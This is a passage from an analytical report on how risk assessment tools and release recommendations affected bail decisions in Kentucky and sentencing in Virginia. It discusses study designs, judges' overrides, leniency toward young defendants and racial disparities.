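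High-risk defendants provide a rough check on how much the release recommendation mattered, because the act's other provisions applied to many of them but they were not recommended for release. Their rate of non-financial release rose by 2 percentage points, compared with 16 for moderate-risk and 22 for low-risk defendants. This suggests that the recommendation caused most of the increase in those two groups. The evidence is weaker in relative terms. The high-risk rate rose from 5% to 7%, an increase of 40%, and the same proportional increase would have taken the low-risk rate from 35% to 49% without any recommendation. The recommendation would then account for only 8 of the low-risk group's 22 points. High-risk defendants are also an imperfect comparison if the lack of a recommendation made judges stricter with them. Albright later re-analysed the same reform to isolate the effect of the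 recommendation.

The small, 4-point rise in releases is harder to attribute to the recommendation, because other parts of the act may have caused some of it by making it easier to get out quickly on cash bail. The release section also gave most defendants a credit of $100 towards their bail for each day or part of a day in jail. Someone with a $300 bail could earn their release within three days without paying anything, even if the judge had ignored the recommendation. Judges could refuse the credit to anyone they considered a flight risk or a danger, but had to give their reasons in writing. The act also capped bail for some offences at the amount of the fine and court costs.

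The act's citation rule could have had the opposite effect. If it kept the easiest cases away from bail judges, a simple comparison would understate how much more lenient judges had become and overstate how much the reform increased missed court dates and new arrests.

The fading is also less certain than the jump, because Stevenson had to measure it by comparing decisions in 2016 with a trend from before June 2011. Many things other than judges' habits can change in that time, including the kinds of crime that lead to arrest. But other observers saw the same pattern, including Ashley Spalding, research director of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, who told The Intercept that judges were "overriding the findings of the risk assessment tool".

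### A similar result in Texas and a different one in Pennsylvania

*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that the effects of risk assessment faded even faster in Travis County, Texas. The county introduced its risk assessment policy overnight, so the study could compare defendants from just before and just after the change, using a regression discontinuity with the date as the cut-off. Non-financial bonds rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

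Because the window is short, a slow change in crime or policing is unlikely to explain the result. The Kentucky finding is also more believable because judges in another state returned to their earlier practice after a similar reform. The effects lasted for different lengths of time in the two states, perhaps because Kentucky's law recommended release for particular risk levels and covered the whole state, but this is a guess based on only two cases.

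Risk forecasts had better results with Pennsylvania's parole board. In *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions and recidivism* (2017), the criminologist Richard Berk studied forecasts that predicted whether prisoners would be arrested for a violent crime, for a nonviolent crime, or not at all. The board received forecasts for some cases and not others, and which cases had them was close to random. The forecasts had no apparent effect on the share of prisoners released, but they seem to have changed which prisoners the board released. Berk concluded that rearrests fell for both violent and nonviolent crimes.

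The bail simulations predicted this kind of improvement, with about the same number of releases but better choices. The Pennsylvania forecasts did not require the board to become more lenient overall, whereas Kentucky's law called for its judges to do so. The forecasts also separated violent crime from other crime, a distinction that parole boards care about and a single risk level hides. A parole board studies a file before a scheduled decision, while a Kentucky judge set bail in a few minutes over the telephone. Any of these differences could explain why the forecasts were more useful in Pennsylvania. However, Berk's evidence on rearrest is less direct than his evidence on release because it did not come from the near-random comparison.

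### Release without a judge

Kentucky still uses the tool, and state law in force in January 2025 still directs courts to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail by default. The biggest change is that many defendants now leave jail before a judge considers their case.

According to Darcy's *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (2026), within 24 hours of booking, one group of staff enters the arrest details and offers the defendant an interview, while specialists calculate the Public Safety Assessment. Staff then check whether the defendant qualifies for the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol, a set of state Supreme Court rules. The protocol covers low- and moderate-risk people charged with nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanours, and the Kentucky Court of Justice adds certain Class D felonies, the state's least serious kind. Staff must release those who qualify without calling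 a judge. The protocol has been mandatory since 1 January 2017.

Everyone else still goes to a judge, who now gets more information than in 2011. According to Darcy, the judge receives the citation with the account of the alleged offence, the criminal history from Kentucky and other states, and a report with the risk scores and a recommendation. In the early years of the law, an officer described the case by telephone and could pass on the risk level but not the score. The judge can still override the recommendation.

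The protocol is a much stronger default than the one in House Bill 463 for the defendants it covers, because a judge no longer has to agree to their release. *No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) found that Kentucky's automatic release of people arrested for low-level offences cut their total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

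The 43% reduction is not directly comparable with Stevenson's 4-point rise in releases, because it measures hours of detention and covers only low-level arrests. Some of it also probably comes from immediately releasing people who would otherwise have waited for a judge's decision. Even so, it shows that a risk-based rule can substantially reduce detention when it takes effect automatically. Much as in Stevenson's study, missed court dates clearly increased and rearrests changed little. This makes it more likely that releasing people without money at stake leads some of them to miss court. Kentucky now texts defendants reminders of their court dates, which may be a cheaper response than jailing more of them.

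In April 2020, a state Supreme Court order expanded automatic release during the pandemic. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy (2020) argued from court data that releasing more people had not compromised public safety, and called for making the order permanent. But data from 2020 are weak evidence for that claim, because courts postponed hearings and daily life changed in ways that could have affected both crime and arrests.

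Lawmakers are still debating how much the default should depend on risk. A bill before the Kentucky General Assembly (2025) would make the conditions of release under that default also depend on the charge, and would create a separate category of "enhanced scrutiny" offences. For some low-risk defendants charged with these offences, judges would still have to order release without requiring money, but could add other conditions.

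## Virginia: judges were lenient to young defendants whom the tool rated high risk

Virginia gave its judges a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 2002. The tool ranked young defendants among the most likely to reoffend, but judges continued to treat them leniently. The clearest disagreement in Virginia was over which people should avoid jail, whereas Kentucky's judges mostly disagreed with the legislature about how many people to release.

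The main evidence comes from Stevenson and Doleac, who published their evaluation in 2024 after circulating a draft in 2019. They detected neither a gain in public safety nor a fall in incarceration. Judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims of their own.

### The tool and the box on the cover sheet

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85% of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, lawmakers set a goal of diverting 25% of the lowest-risk drug and property offenders who would otherwise go to jail or prison. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, describe this as an attempt to avoid a fiscal "collapse" of the prison system. The new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission built a tool to identify these people, tried it in a few courts, and launched a revised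 version statewide on 1 July 2002.

The commission developed the risk score from a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders. The score predicts whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. Its inputs are the type of offence, any additional offences, sex, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, and earlier felony convictions and adult incarcerations. The tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. Anyone with a current or past conviction for a violent crime is ineligible.

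A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets after conviction. The judge receives a cover sheet showing the recommended sentence range and, just below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A tick in the box means the defendant scored below the cut-off. The judge can find the score itself in the worksheets behind the cover sheet, but it is only a ranking, with no stated chance of reoffending.

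A ticked box is a recommendation for diversion. For someone facing prison, which in Virginia means more than 12 months, diversion is probation or a shorter jail term. For someone facing jail, it is probation or another sentence without custody.

Judges can easily ignore a ticked box. They must give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, but a tick widens the guidelines to include both diversion and the original jail term, so they can choose either without explanation. Kentucky's judges at least had to give a pretrial officer a brief reason. Virginia judges need more effort to be lenient when the box is empty, because diversion then falls outside the guidelines and they have to justify it in writing.

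### How age can remove a recommendation

Stevenson and Doleac report that being under 30 adds 13 points to the risk score, while having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult adds only 9.

Suppose three men have committed the same theft and face the same guideline sentence. They differ only in age and in how often they have been incarcerated. Two of them are 50, so the risk tool gives them no points for age.

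| Defendant | Earlier adult incarcerations | Score | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 | None | 10 points below the cut-off | Ticked |
| Aged 50 | Five | 1 point below the cut-off | Ticked |
| Aged 24 | None | 3 points above the cut-off | Empty |

The 24-year-old loses the recommendation purely because of his age. The older man with five earlier incarcerations keeps his.

In real cases, too, defendants aged 23 or over were 15 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than younger defendants with the same guideline sentence.

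A judge who sees an empty box may not know that age is the reason. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) worry that if a tool's heavy reliance on age isn't fully transparent, judges may never weigh a young defendant's lesser blame against the higher risk. A careful judge in Virginia could find the 13 points on the worksheet, but the cover sheet doesn't show them.

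### Changes in both directions, with no net fall in incarceration

The tick in the box probably influenced judges, but we don't know by how much. The 2019 draft estimates that, in the first two years, people who scored just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people just below it, and that their sentences were about 23% longer. The published *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) gives almost the same estimate for sentence length, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 45%.

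Even so, judges diverted only 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, according to the draft. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a law article that cites the study, gives override rates of 57% for recommendations to divert and 27% for recommendations against diversion. As in the Dane County trial, judges overrode one kind of advice much more often than the other, but in Virginia it was the lenient kind.

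To find the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac used difference-in-differences. They compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones before and after July 2002, using about 65,000 sentences from four years. The published appendix gives these estimates of how much the tool changed outcomes for eligible defendants:

| Outcome | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Sentenced to jail or prison | +1.0 percentage points | 0.8 |
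| Length of sentence | +0.2 months | 0.2 |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 points | 0.5 |
| New felony charge within three years of sentencing | +0.6 points | 0.8 |
| New felony conviction within three years of release | +1.6 points | 0.6 |

The estimates in every row except the last are less than about twice their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance. The last row suggests that reoffending rose. One such result among many measures is weak evidence that the tool caused crime, but it doesn't suggest that the tool prevented any.

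The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large benefit. About 12% of eligible defendants had a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing. The confidence interval for the change in this rate includes a fall of at most about 0.3 percentage points. The draft reported some signs of fewer new charges after five to seven years, but the published estimates do not show them.

The tool's measured effect may be diluted, because about 30% of the defendants who seemed eligible had no risk assessment on file. Officials were less likely to complete one when a plea agreement had already fixed the sentence. But the estimated change in incarceration is a very small increase, so adjusting for the missing assessments would not turn it into the reduction lawmakers wanted.

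Judges became harsher towards people whose box was not ticked, so incarceration did not fall. After Virginia introduced the tool, sentences tracked predicted risk about a quarter more closely. Lawmakers had meant a tick to encourage leniency, but judges and prosecutors apparently also treated an unticked box as a reason for harsher sentences.

This also helps to explain why a separate study could look more encouraging. *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), a Tulane University summary of research on more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, reports that the tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders significantly more likely to avoid incarceration. That can be true even if the total number of people in jail stays the same. The summary also reports apparent discrimination against Black offenders.

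The tool's influence faded too. The gap in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, had shrunk a year later, and in most later periods was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who received diversion fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Judges may have lost interest once the training and publicity ended, or tried the tool and learned little from it. The Kentucky and Travis County reforms faded in much the same way.

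### Overrides that favoured the young

To estimate the tool's effect on young defendants, Stevenson and Doleac added a comparison between young and older defendants to the difference-in-differences. Suppose the incarceration rate among eligible defendants rises from 70% to 75% for the young and stays at 80% for the older ones. The rate for the young has then risen by 5 percentage points relative to the rate for older defendants. If this relative increase is 1 point among ineligible defendants, whom the tool can't have affected, the tool's estimated effect on the young is 4 points.

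In the real data, the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 also rose by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences became about 12% longer. The published appendix repeats the analysis with different time periods and comparison groups, and the estimates stay between 3.9 and 4.9 points.

The young would have fared much worse if judges had followed every recommendation. The 2019 draft estimated that full adherence would have raised their relative incarceration rate by 15 points. The exact number depends on what "following" means, because a ticked box doesn't specify a sentence and an empty one leaves the judge with a range. The appendix tries four definitions:

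| Sentences under full adherence | Incarceration of all eligible defendants | Incarceration of under-23s relative to older defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk people get no custody, others keep their real sentences | −19 points | +12 points |
| Low-risk people facing jail get no custody, those facing prison get 12 months in jail, others keep their real sentences | −7 points | +8 points |
| As above, but others get the average sentence for their score and guideline range | +5 points | +11 points |
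| Low-risk people get no custody, others get the average sentence | −7 points | +16 points |

If judges had fully followed the tool, young defendants would have faced more incarceration. Judges imposed about a quarter to a half of that increase, depending on the definition used.

Three of the four definitions also predict a substantial fall in overall incarceration. The exception is probably due to the method, which gives everyone above the cut-off an average sentence. That average is almost never zero, so nearly all of them are counted as going into custody, including many whom judges actually diverted.

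By using their discretion, judges kept many young people out of jail, but they also prevented most or all of the reduction in incarceration that the tool was supposed to produce in the state.

### Why leniency to the young limits the gain in safety

Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so judges who won't jail people for being young are setting aside much of what the tool has to offer. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A court has 200 defendants and room to jail 100. The defendants fall into four groups of 50. If all of them stayed free, the number in each group who would commit a new felony is:

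- young with a long record: 18
- young with a short record: 14
- older with a long record: 10
- older with a short record: 6

Assume that jail prevents these felonies and has no other effect on crime.

| Whom the court jails | Young people jailed | People prevented from committing a new felony |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each group | 50 | 24 |
| The 100 people with the highest risk | 100 | 32 |
| Everyone with a long record, young or old | 50 | 28 |

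A simulation comparing the first two rows would predict that the tool prevents 8 more people from offending. If judges accept the tool's ranking but refuse to jail more young people than before, the result is the third row, where the tool prevents only 4 more.

The gain may be even smaller, because judges can see a defendant's record without a tool, and many of them probably already jail people with long records. For those judges, the third row is the starting point. The tool can help them prevent more crime only if it leads them to jail more young people, which they may be unwilling to do.

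Nobody knows how many crimes would have been prevented in Virginia if judges had always followed the tool. Stevenson and Doleac simulated sentences but not reoffending, because they would have had to guess what incarcerated people would have done if free. They based their finding that leniency limited the gain in safety on the importance of age in the tool's predictions and on how judges treated young defendants.

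### Blame or misjudged risk

When a judge diverts a 20-year-old with a high score, Stevenson and Doleac think the more likely reason is that the judge considers the defendant less to blame than a 40-year-old who committed the same crime. They think it less likely that the judge is underestimating the danger.

The law has long reflected this view of youth, and judges have probably absorbed some of it. Every state has a separate justice system for juveniles, and several have special provisions for offenders in their late teens or early twenties. When Stevenson and Doleac wrote their draft, some states were extending juvenile courts to older ages, and Vermont planned to include people up to age 20.

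The overrides are also consistent with leniency toward young defendants. Among people with the same risk score and guideline sentence, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older defendants to receive diversion, whether or not the tool recommended it. The published appendix shows that their sentences were also about 23% shorter, after controlling for the judge and for a second, more detailed prediction of reoffending. Adding that prediction barely changes the result. If judges were lenient because something else in the young defendants' records made them look safe, the prediction should have explained at least part of the difference.

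Judges were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people than the score suggested. The tool uses employment to predict reoffending, so judges who were only trying to forecast crime would have little reason to favour the unemployed. But being out of work is a plausible reason for mercy towards someone who stole.

None of this proves that judges predicted risk correctly. A judge might believe that a young man will grow out of crime, or that prison would make him worse. Either prediction may be right over ten years even if he is likely to reoffend within three. We can't tell from sentencing records whether judges were lenient because of such predictions or because they thought young defendants were less to blame. Part of the leniency may also come from prosecutors, since nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas and some plea agreements fix the sentence.

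A more accurate tool, or better training in how to read it, might correct a judge's mistaken forecasts but wouldn't change the judge's view that young people deserve less punishment. If that view is common, the New York bail simulation and others like it may have counted some deliberate leniency as error and overstated the gains from using a tool.

### Did jail cause crime, or was the prediction too weak?

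Leniency toward young defendants might not be the only reason that reoffending didn't fall. Perhaps incarceration makes people more likely to offend after release, so that the extra time served by higher-risk defendants cancelled out the benefit of keeping them in custody.

In their draft, Stevenson and Doleac used the cut-off to test whether custody eventually led to more crime. People just above the cut-off spent more time in custody than nearly identical people just below it, but were 8 percentage points less likely to be charged with a new felony within three years and 6 points less likely within seven.

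The size of this effect is hard to believe. The share of them sent to jail or prison was only 6 points higher, so longer sentences for the rest would have to explain part of the 8-point fall. The effect also disappears when the outcome is new convictions instead of new charges. The finding is still evidence against the theory, since there is no sign of the increase the theory predicts. But it applies only to people near the cut-off, and custody could have worse effects on people with much higher scores.

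The other possibility is that the tool predicted reoffending poorly, and the evidence for this is stronger. Its AUC was only 0.579, whereas pretrial tools usually score 0.64 to 0.73. Stevenson and Doleac also built a random forest with many more inputs, including race and exact age, but its AUC was only 0.591, so a more sophisticated model would have made little difference.

The figure is low partly because the people the tool scores are so alike. All of them have committed a drug or property felony, have no violent record and face jail or prison. Ranking them by risk is harder than telling a 19-year-old car thief from a 70-year-old who has just served 40 years.

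The tool still had some ability to predict reoffending. Among people who avoided custody, those in the riskiest tenth were about 14 percentage points more likely to reoffend than those in the safest tenth. The commission's own check in 2012 found that the tool predicted better than this. Garrett and Monahan report that 12% of lower-risk drug offenders reoffended, against 44% of higher-risk ones. If the two groups were equal in size, that would imply an AUC of about 0.70. The two evaluations covered different groups of offenders and probably different versions of the tool, which may be why their results differ so much.

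Weak prediction and leniency to the young probably both help explain why reoffending did not fall. The tool's AUC was below 0.6, so judges would have prevented only a modest amount of crime even if they had always followed it. In practice, they also declined to act on youth, one of its strongest predictors. Reoffending did not fall even in the courts that responded most to the ticked box, but judges there were about as lenient to the young as judges elsewhere, so we can't tell from this result which problem mattered more.

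### Race

The score does not use race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. The inputs that contributed most to the gap were earlier incarcerations, employment, sex and marital status.

This gap in scores did not detectably change sentencing across the state. The published estimates of the tool's effect on the relative incarceration of Black defendants are all close to zero or slightly negative. The data on sentence length are less precise, and the draft's results do not rule out a relative increase of 12%.

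Racial disparities appeared to grow in the courts where judges responded most to the tool. The draft found that sentences for Black defendants there became about 17% longer relative to those for white defendants. Their relative incarceration rate also rose by about 4 percentage points, though the evidence for this is weaker. The disparities grew partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. The judges who responded most may differ from other judges in other ways, so it isn't clear that disparities would also grow if all judges used the tool more.

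In the appendix's statewide analysis, Black defendants received sentences roughly 12% longer than comparable defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. Judges' discretion added to the disadvantage Black defendants faced, even though it reduced the disadvantage for young defendants.

Full adherence would have hurt young defendants much more than Black defendants, although both groups have high scores. Without the tool, judges were lenient to the young, and strict use of the score would have ended that leniency. Judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly, so strict use would have changed less for them. In the four versions of full adherence, the effect on Black defendants' relative incarceration ranges from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 3.

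Virginia later removed employment and marital status from the tool. The draft found no sign that the revision changed racial disparities, incarceration or reoffending.

### What judges thought of the tool, and what else they could offer

In Virginia's sentencing records for the 2016 financial year, Garrett and Monahan found that judges were still overriding most of the tool's recommendations for alternative sentences. The tool rated 3,396 people as low-risk, and 1,433 of them (42%) received an alternative sentence. Another 941 people received one despite scoring above the cut-off. Among people with a recorded score, about two in five alternative sentences therefore went to someone the tool had not recommended.

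Diversion rates varied widely between judges. One judge diverted 7% of low-risk defendants and another diverted 85%. For defendants above the cut-off, the rates ranged from 0% to 60%. Some of this variation may reflect differences in the cases or in local services, but low-risk defendants' chances of avoiding prison evidently depended a great deal on the courtroom where they were sentenced.

Garrett and Monahan also surveyed the judges. A strong majority agreed that a sentence should take account of the risk of reoffending, but a sizeable minority were very uncomfortable using a risk assessment tool to do so. One judge reported paying little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges had received almost no training on the tool. Stevenson and Doleac cite figures from the same survey showing that only half of the judges said they always or almost always considered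 the tool's results, and 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience.

A strong majority of judges also told Garrett and Monahan that their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. Courts in areas with more mental health and addiction services tended to use alternative sentences more often.

If a woman convicted of possessing cocaine has her box ticked, a judge in a county with a good treatment programme can send her there. A judge in a county without one may have to choose between jail and ordinary probation, and may choose jail even while agreeing that she is low-risk. Paying for a treatment programme might change that decision, but retraining the judge or improving the prediction would not. However, the link between services and diversion is only a correlation, and places that fund treatment may also have more lenient judges.

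### Shorter sentences from a tool meant to lengthen them

Virginia introduced a separate tool for people convicted of rape or sexual assault in July 2001. Its score predicts a new arrest for a sex offence or another crime against a person within five years of release. Scores that reach the first, second or third cut-off raise the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%. If the guidelines allow up to 10 years, a judge can then impose up to 15, 20 or 40 years and still comply with them. A low score does not change the top of the range.

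Judges responded to the higher scores as intended, giving defendants just above the first cut-off sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. But across all rape cases, the incarceration rate fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Judges must have become more lenient to defendants with low scores, by enough to outweigh the longer sentences for the rest.

*The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) reported that sentences for sexual assault rose. The reform raised the top of the guideline range for both rape and sexual assault, but raised the bottom only for sexual assault. A judge who wanted to be lenient in a sexual assault case was therefore more likely to have to depart from the guidelines and justify it.

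Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score worked as a "political shield" that judges could point to if a lenient sentence went wrong. Several Virginia judges offered this explanation in interviews. A judge can face public anger for giving a short sentence for rape, especially if the person offends again. Voters removed the California judge Aaron Persky from office after he sentenced a Stanford student in 2016 to six months in jail for sexual assault. A low score could shield judges from such anger without giving them any new information about the defendant.

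Alternatively, the tool may have convinced judges that many defendants were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac doubt this because the score only ranks defendants against each other and gives no probability of reoffending. Their objection is reasonable but not decisive, because a judge who had assumed that everyone convicted of rape was highly dangerous might still be reassured by a low score. Sex offenders also made up only about 3% of the sample, so the number of cases is small. The Virginia records can't show whether judges felt better informed or better protected from blame. Albright's later study of Kentucky offers more direct evidence on whether recommendations shift blame.

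## How a recommendation changes decisions when the prediction stays the same

Most places introduce predictions and recommendations together, so nobody can tell which of them changed decisions. Judges in Kentucky could already hear a defendant's risk level when House Bill 463 added a release recommendation in June 2011, so researchers can study the recommendation's effect separately.

Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised non-financial release by 30–40% among defendants close to the cut-off. She argues that judges faced less blame for mistakes because, if a released defendant committed a crime, they could point out that state law had recommended the release. The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence that the recommendation changed decisions.

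### What a mistake costs the judge

In Albright's model, judges set bail with an eye to their own reputations. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the defendant will commit misconduct if released without money bail.
- *M* is the cost to the judge if that happens.
- *q* is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail.
- *D* is the cost to the judge of keeping someone in jail.

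The judge grants non-financial release when *pM* < *qD*, or equivalently when *p* < *qD*/*M*. Misconduct by someone who had to pay bail does not appear in the formula, because nobody in the model blames a judge for being strict.

Lenient mistakes are visible and harsh ones usually are not, so *M* is large and *D* is harder for a judge to feel. McKay describes a man who was arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail awaiting trial because he could not pay $7,500.

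Suppose the judge thinks the man with 12 points from the beginning of this report has a 15% chance of misconduct. Let *q* be 0.5 and, in arbitrary units, let *D* be 2 and *M* be 10. The expected loss from releasing him is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 and the expected loss from money bail is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the judge sets money bail. This judge would release only people whose chance of misconduct is below 10%.

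Now the state recommends release. If a recommendation only conveys a prediction, the judge learns only what the pretrial officer had already said, that the man is at low or moderate risk. The judge's estimate stays at 15% and the man still has to pay.

If the recommendation instead partly protects the judge from blame, *M* might fall from 10 to 6. Releasing the man then has an expected loss of 0.9, which is less than 1, so he goes home without paying. The judge's limit rises from 10% to about 17%. Nothing changes for a defendant with 14 points, because the law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

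If recommendations only give judges information, bail decisions should stay the same. If they reduce the consequences judges face for a visible mistake, non-financial release should rise for people with scores of 13 or less and stay the same for everyone else.

One of Albright's examples suggests that the model is too simple. After a defendant released on low bail killed six people, the Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. Albright uses the case to argue that going against a tool exposes an official to more blame. But the defendant had to pay bail, so requiring money does not always protect officials from blame, contrary to the model's assumption.

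### Comparing the same defendants' scores before and after the law

To test the predictions, Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, when the checklist did not change. The court records contained only risk levels, so she rebuilt each score from its components, which let her compare defendants who scored 13 with those who scored 14.

Her first design is a difference-in-differences that uses high-risk defendants as the comparison group. Non-financial release rose by 15 or 16 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, an increase of about 50% from a starting rate of 31%.

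The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13 and was usually between 10 and 20 percentage points. Among people who scored 0, the rate rose from 60% to about 75%. Among people who scored 13, it rose from 18% to about 28%, a much larger increase relative to the starting rate.

In Albright's data, high-risk defendants' rates were nearly identical before and after the law. Stevenson's figures showed a slight rise for this group, which left some doubt about how much of the change came from the recommendation and how much from a general rise. Albright's data cover a shorter period and leave out the offences affected by the citation rule.

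Her second design, differences-in-discontinuities, uses only defendants with scores close to the cut-off of 14. After the law, defendants just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get non-financial release than defendants just above it. The recommendation can't explain all of that gap, because the risk label also changes from "moderate" to "high" at 14, and the share of defendants with past felony convictions rises from about 40% to about 60%.

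Both of those differences existed before the law, when there was no recommendation, and the gap was then 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation. Among people with a score of 14, 16% got non-financial release, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

The two designs give different estimates of the effect, even for similar people. The first gives 10 points at a score of 13, while the second gives 6 points at the cut-off. Both rely on less than three months of decisions from before the law, so the estimate of the gap at the cut-off in that period is especially imprecise. The short period also makes it hard to check whether the two groups were already on different trends, although Albright found no sign that they were.

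### Judges who had ignored the risk level

House Bill 463 also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been an optional part of the telephone call. This could explain part of the result, because some judges may have begun to hear a prediction and a recommendation at the same time.

Albright estimated how often this happened by looking at the other cut-off, between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation stays the same. If the gap at that cut-off changed after the law, that would suggest that more judges had started to use the labels.

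| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 to 6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high (13 to 14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

*Each gap is the difference in non-financial release between people just below and just above the cut-off.*

If judges respond to the label by the same amount whenever they hear it, they used it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9, the ratio of the two gaps in the first row).

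In the remaining 20% of cases, the label was new as well as the recommendation. The corrected effect of the recommendation is therefore

*R* = 6.2 − 0.20*L*,

where *L* is the effect of being labelled moderate instead of high. Albright could not measure *L* directly, but she could limit it. The gap of 6.5 points before the law consists of 80% of *L* plus the effect of the extra felony convictions. If those convictions made judges stricter or had no effect, *L* can be at most 6.5/0.80, or 8.1 points. The recommendation's own effect then lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is where the estimate of 30–40% comes from.

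That range understates the real uncertainty because it reflects only variation in *L* and treats the measured gaps as exact. The 2-point change at the lower cut-off, which produces the 80% figure, is too small to distinguish from zero. The calculation also assumes that judges used the labels equally often at both cut-offs.

A simpler check avoids most of these assumptions. About 7% of cases involved a misdemeanour and a defendant with no risk factors: no earlier convictions, no missed court dates and no other pending case. Judges could see that these defendants were low-risk without a label, yet non-financial release in this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. It is hard to attribute that rise to judges learning that the defendants were low-risk.

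Older accounts of the study give a higher estimate near the cut-off. The estimated increase there was 50%, or 7.6 percentage points, in Albright's March 2024 draft, 40% by November 2024, and 30–40% in the April 2025 version. The separate estimate of about 50% for all low- and moderate-risk defendants has not changed, but it does not correct for judges who had ignored the risk level.

### Different judges, different defendants

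The March 2024 draft also includes an analysis by race, which Albright left out of the 2025 version. In that analysis, the recommendation raised non-financial release among defendants at low or moderate risk by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

Before the law, Black and white defendants in these risk groups had similar chances of non-financial release. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to get it than Black defendants with the same score and recommendation, so differences in scores can't explain the gap.

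According to the draft, if judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get non-financial release, because more of them were rated high-risk. In practice they were 9.3 points less likely, so judges' discretion made the disparity larger than the tool alone would have.

Most of the gap came from differences between judges. When Albright let the response to the law vary by judge, the estimated racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. On average, the response was about 4 points smaller among judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher.

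Stevenson had already traced the widening racial gap to differences between mostly white rural counties and the rest of the state. Albright suggests a possible reason for those differences in a draft paper. Judges in racially mixed places may expect a recommendation to protect them less from political blame. That would fit the blame theory, but the evidence is weak because the link between a judge's response and the race of the defendants is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether the county is rural. Rural and urban judges may differ in workload or local politics, and either could affect how they respond to a new law.

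### Blame, obedience or information

Albright's main results show that a recommendation can change decisions when the risk level stays the same. They do not establish that judges were thinking about blame, because judges may have felt that they ought to respect the legislature's wishes.

The model can include this motive by adding a loss *k* that the judge bears when overriding the recommendation, such as discomfort at going against the law. The judge then grants non-financial release when *pM* < *qD* + *k*. In the earlier example, the expected loss was 1.5 from releasing the man and 1 from money bail. If *k* is 0.6, the judge releases him even though *M* has not changed. Defendants with 14 points or more are unaffected, as under the blame theory.

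The comparison at the cut-off therefore cannot show whether judges follow the recommendation to avoid blame or because they feel they should obey it. It also cannot rule out that they follow it to avoid having to give a reason for an override, though this probably explains little, because saying "flight risk" to an officer is so easy.

Kentucky judges set aside about two-thirds of the recommendations, so they can't have felt very strongly bound to obey them. But the law let them disagree, so a judge could have taken the legislature's view seriously and still set money bail in many cases. The wide differences between judges don't show whether they followed recommendations out of respect for the legislature or fear of criticism, since judges can differ in both.

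We also can't completely rule out that the recommendation changed decisions by giving judges information. Albright assumes that it tells them nothing beyond the risk level, but "moderate" came with no stated probability. A judge could reasonably have concluded that the state would not recommend releasing moderate-risk people if many of them went on to commit crimes. The recommendation would then have lowered *p*. This is less likely for people with no risk factors, but judges had been setting money bail for a third of them, so some judges evidently thought that even these people posed a danger.

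Older research on sentencing guidelines, cited by Albright, raises a similar difficulty. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low still affected the sentences judges imposed. Because the errors contained no real information about the defendants, this shows that the recommendation itself had an effect. However, a judge who didn't notice the error could have taken the number as a sign of how serious the case was.

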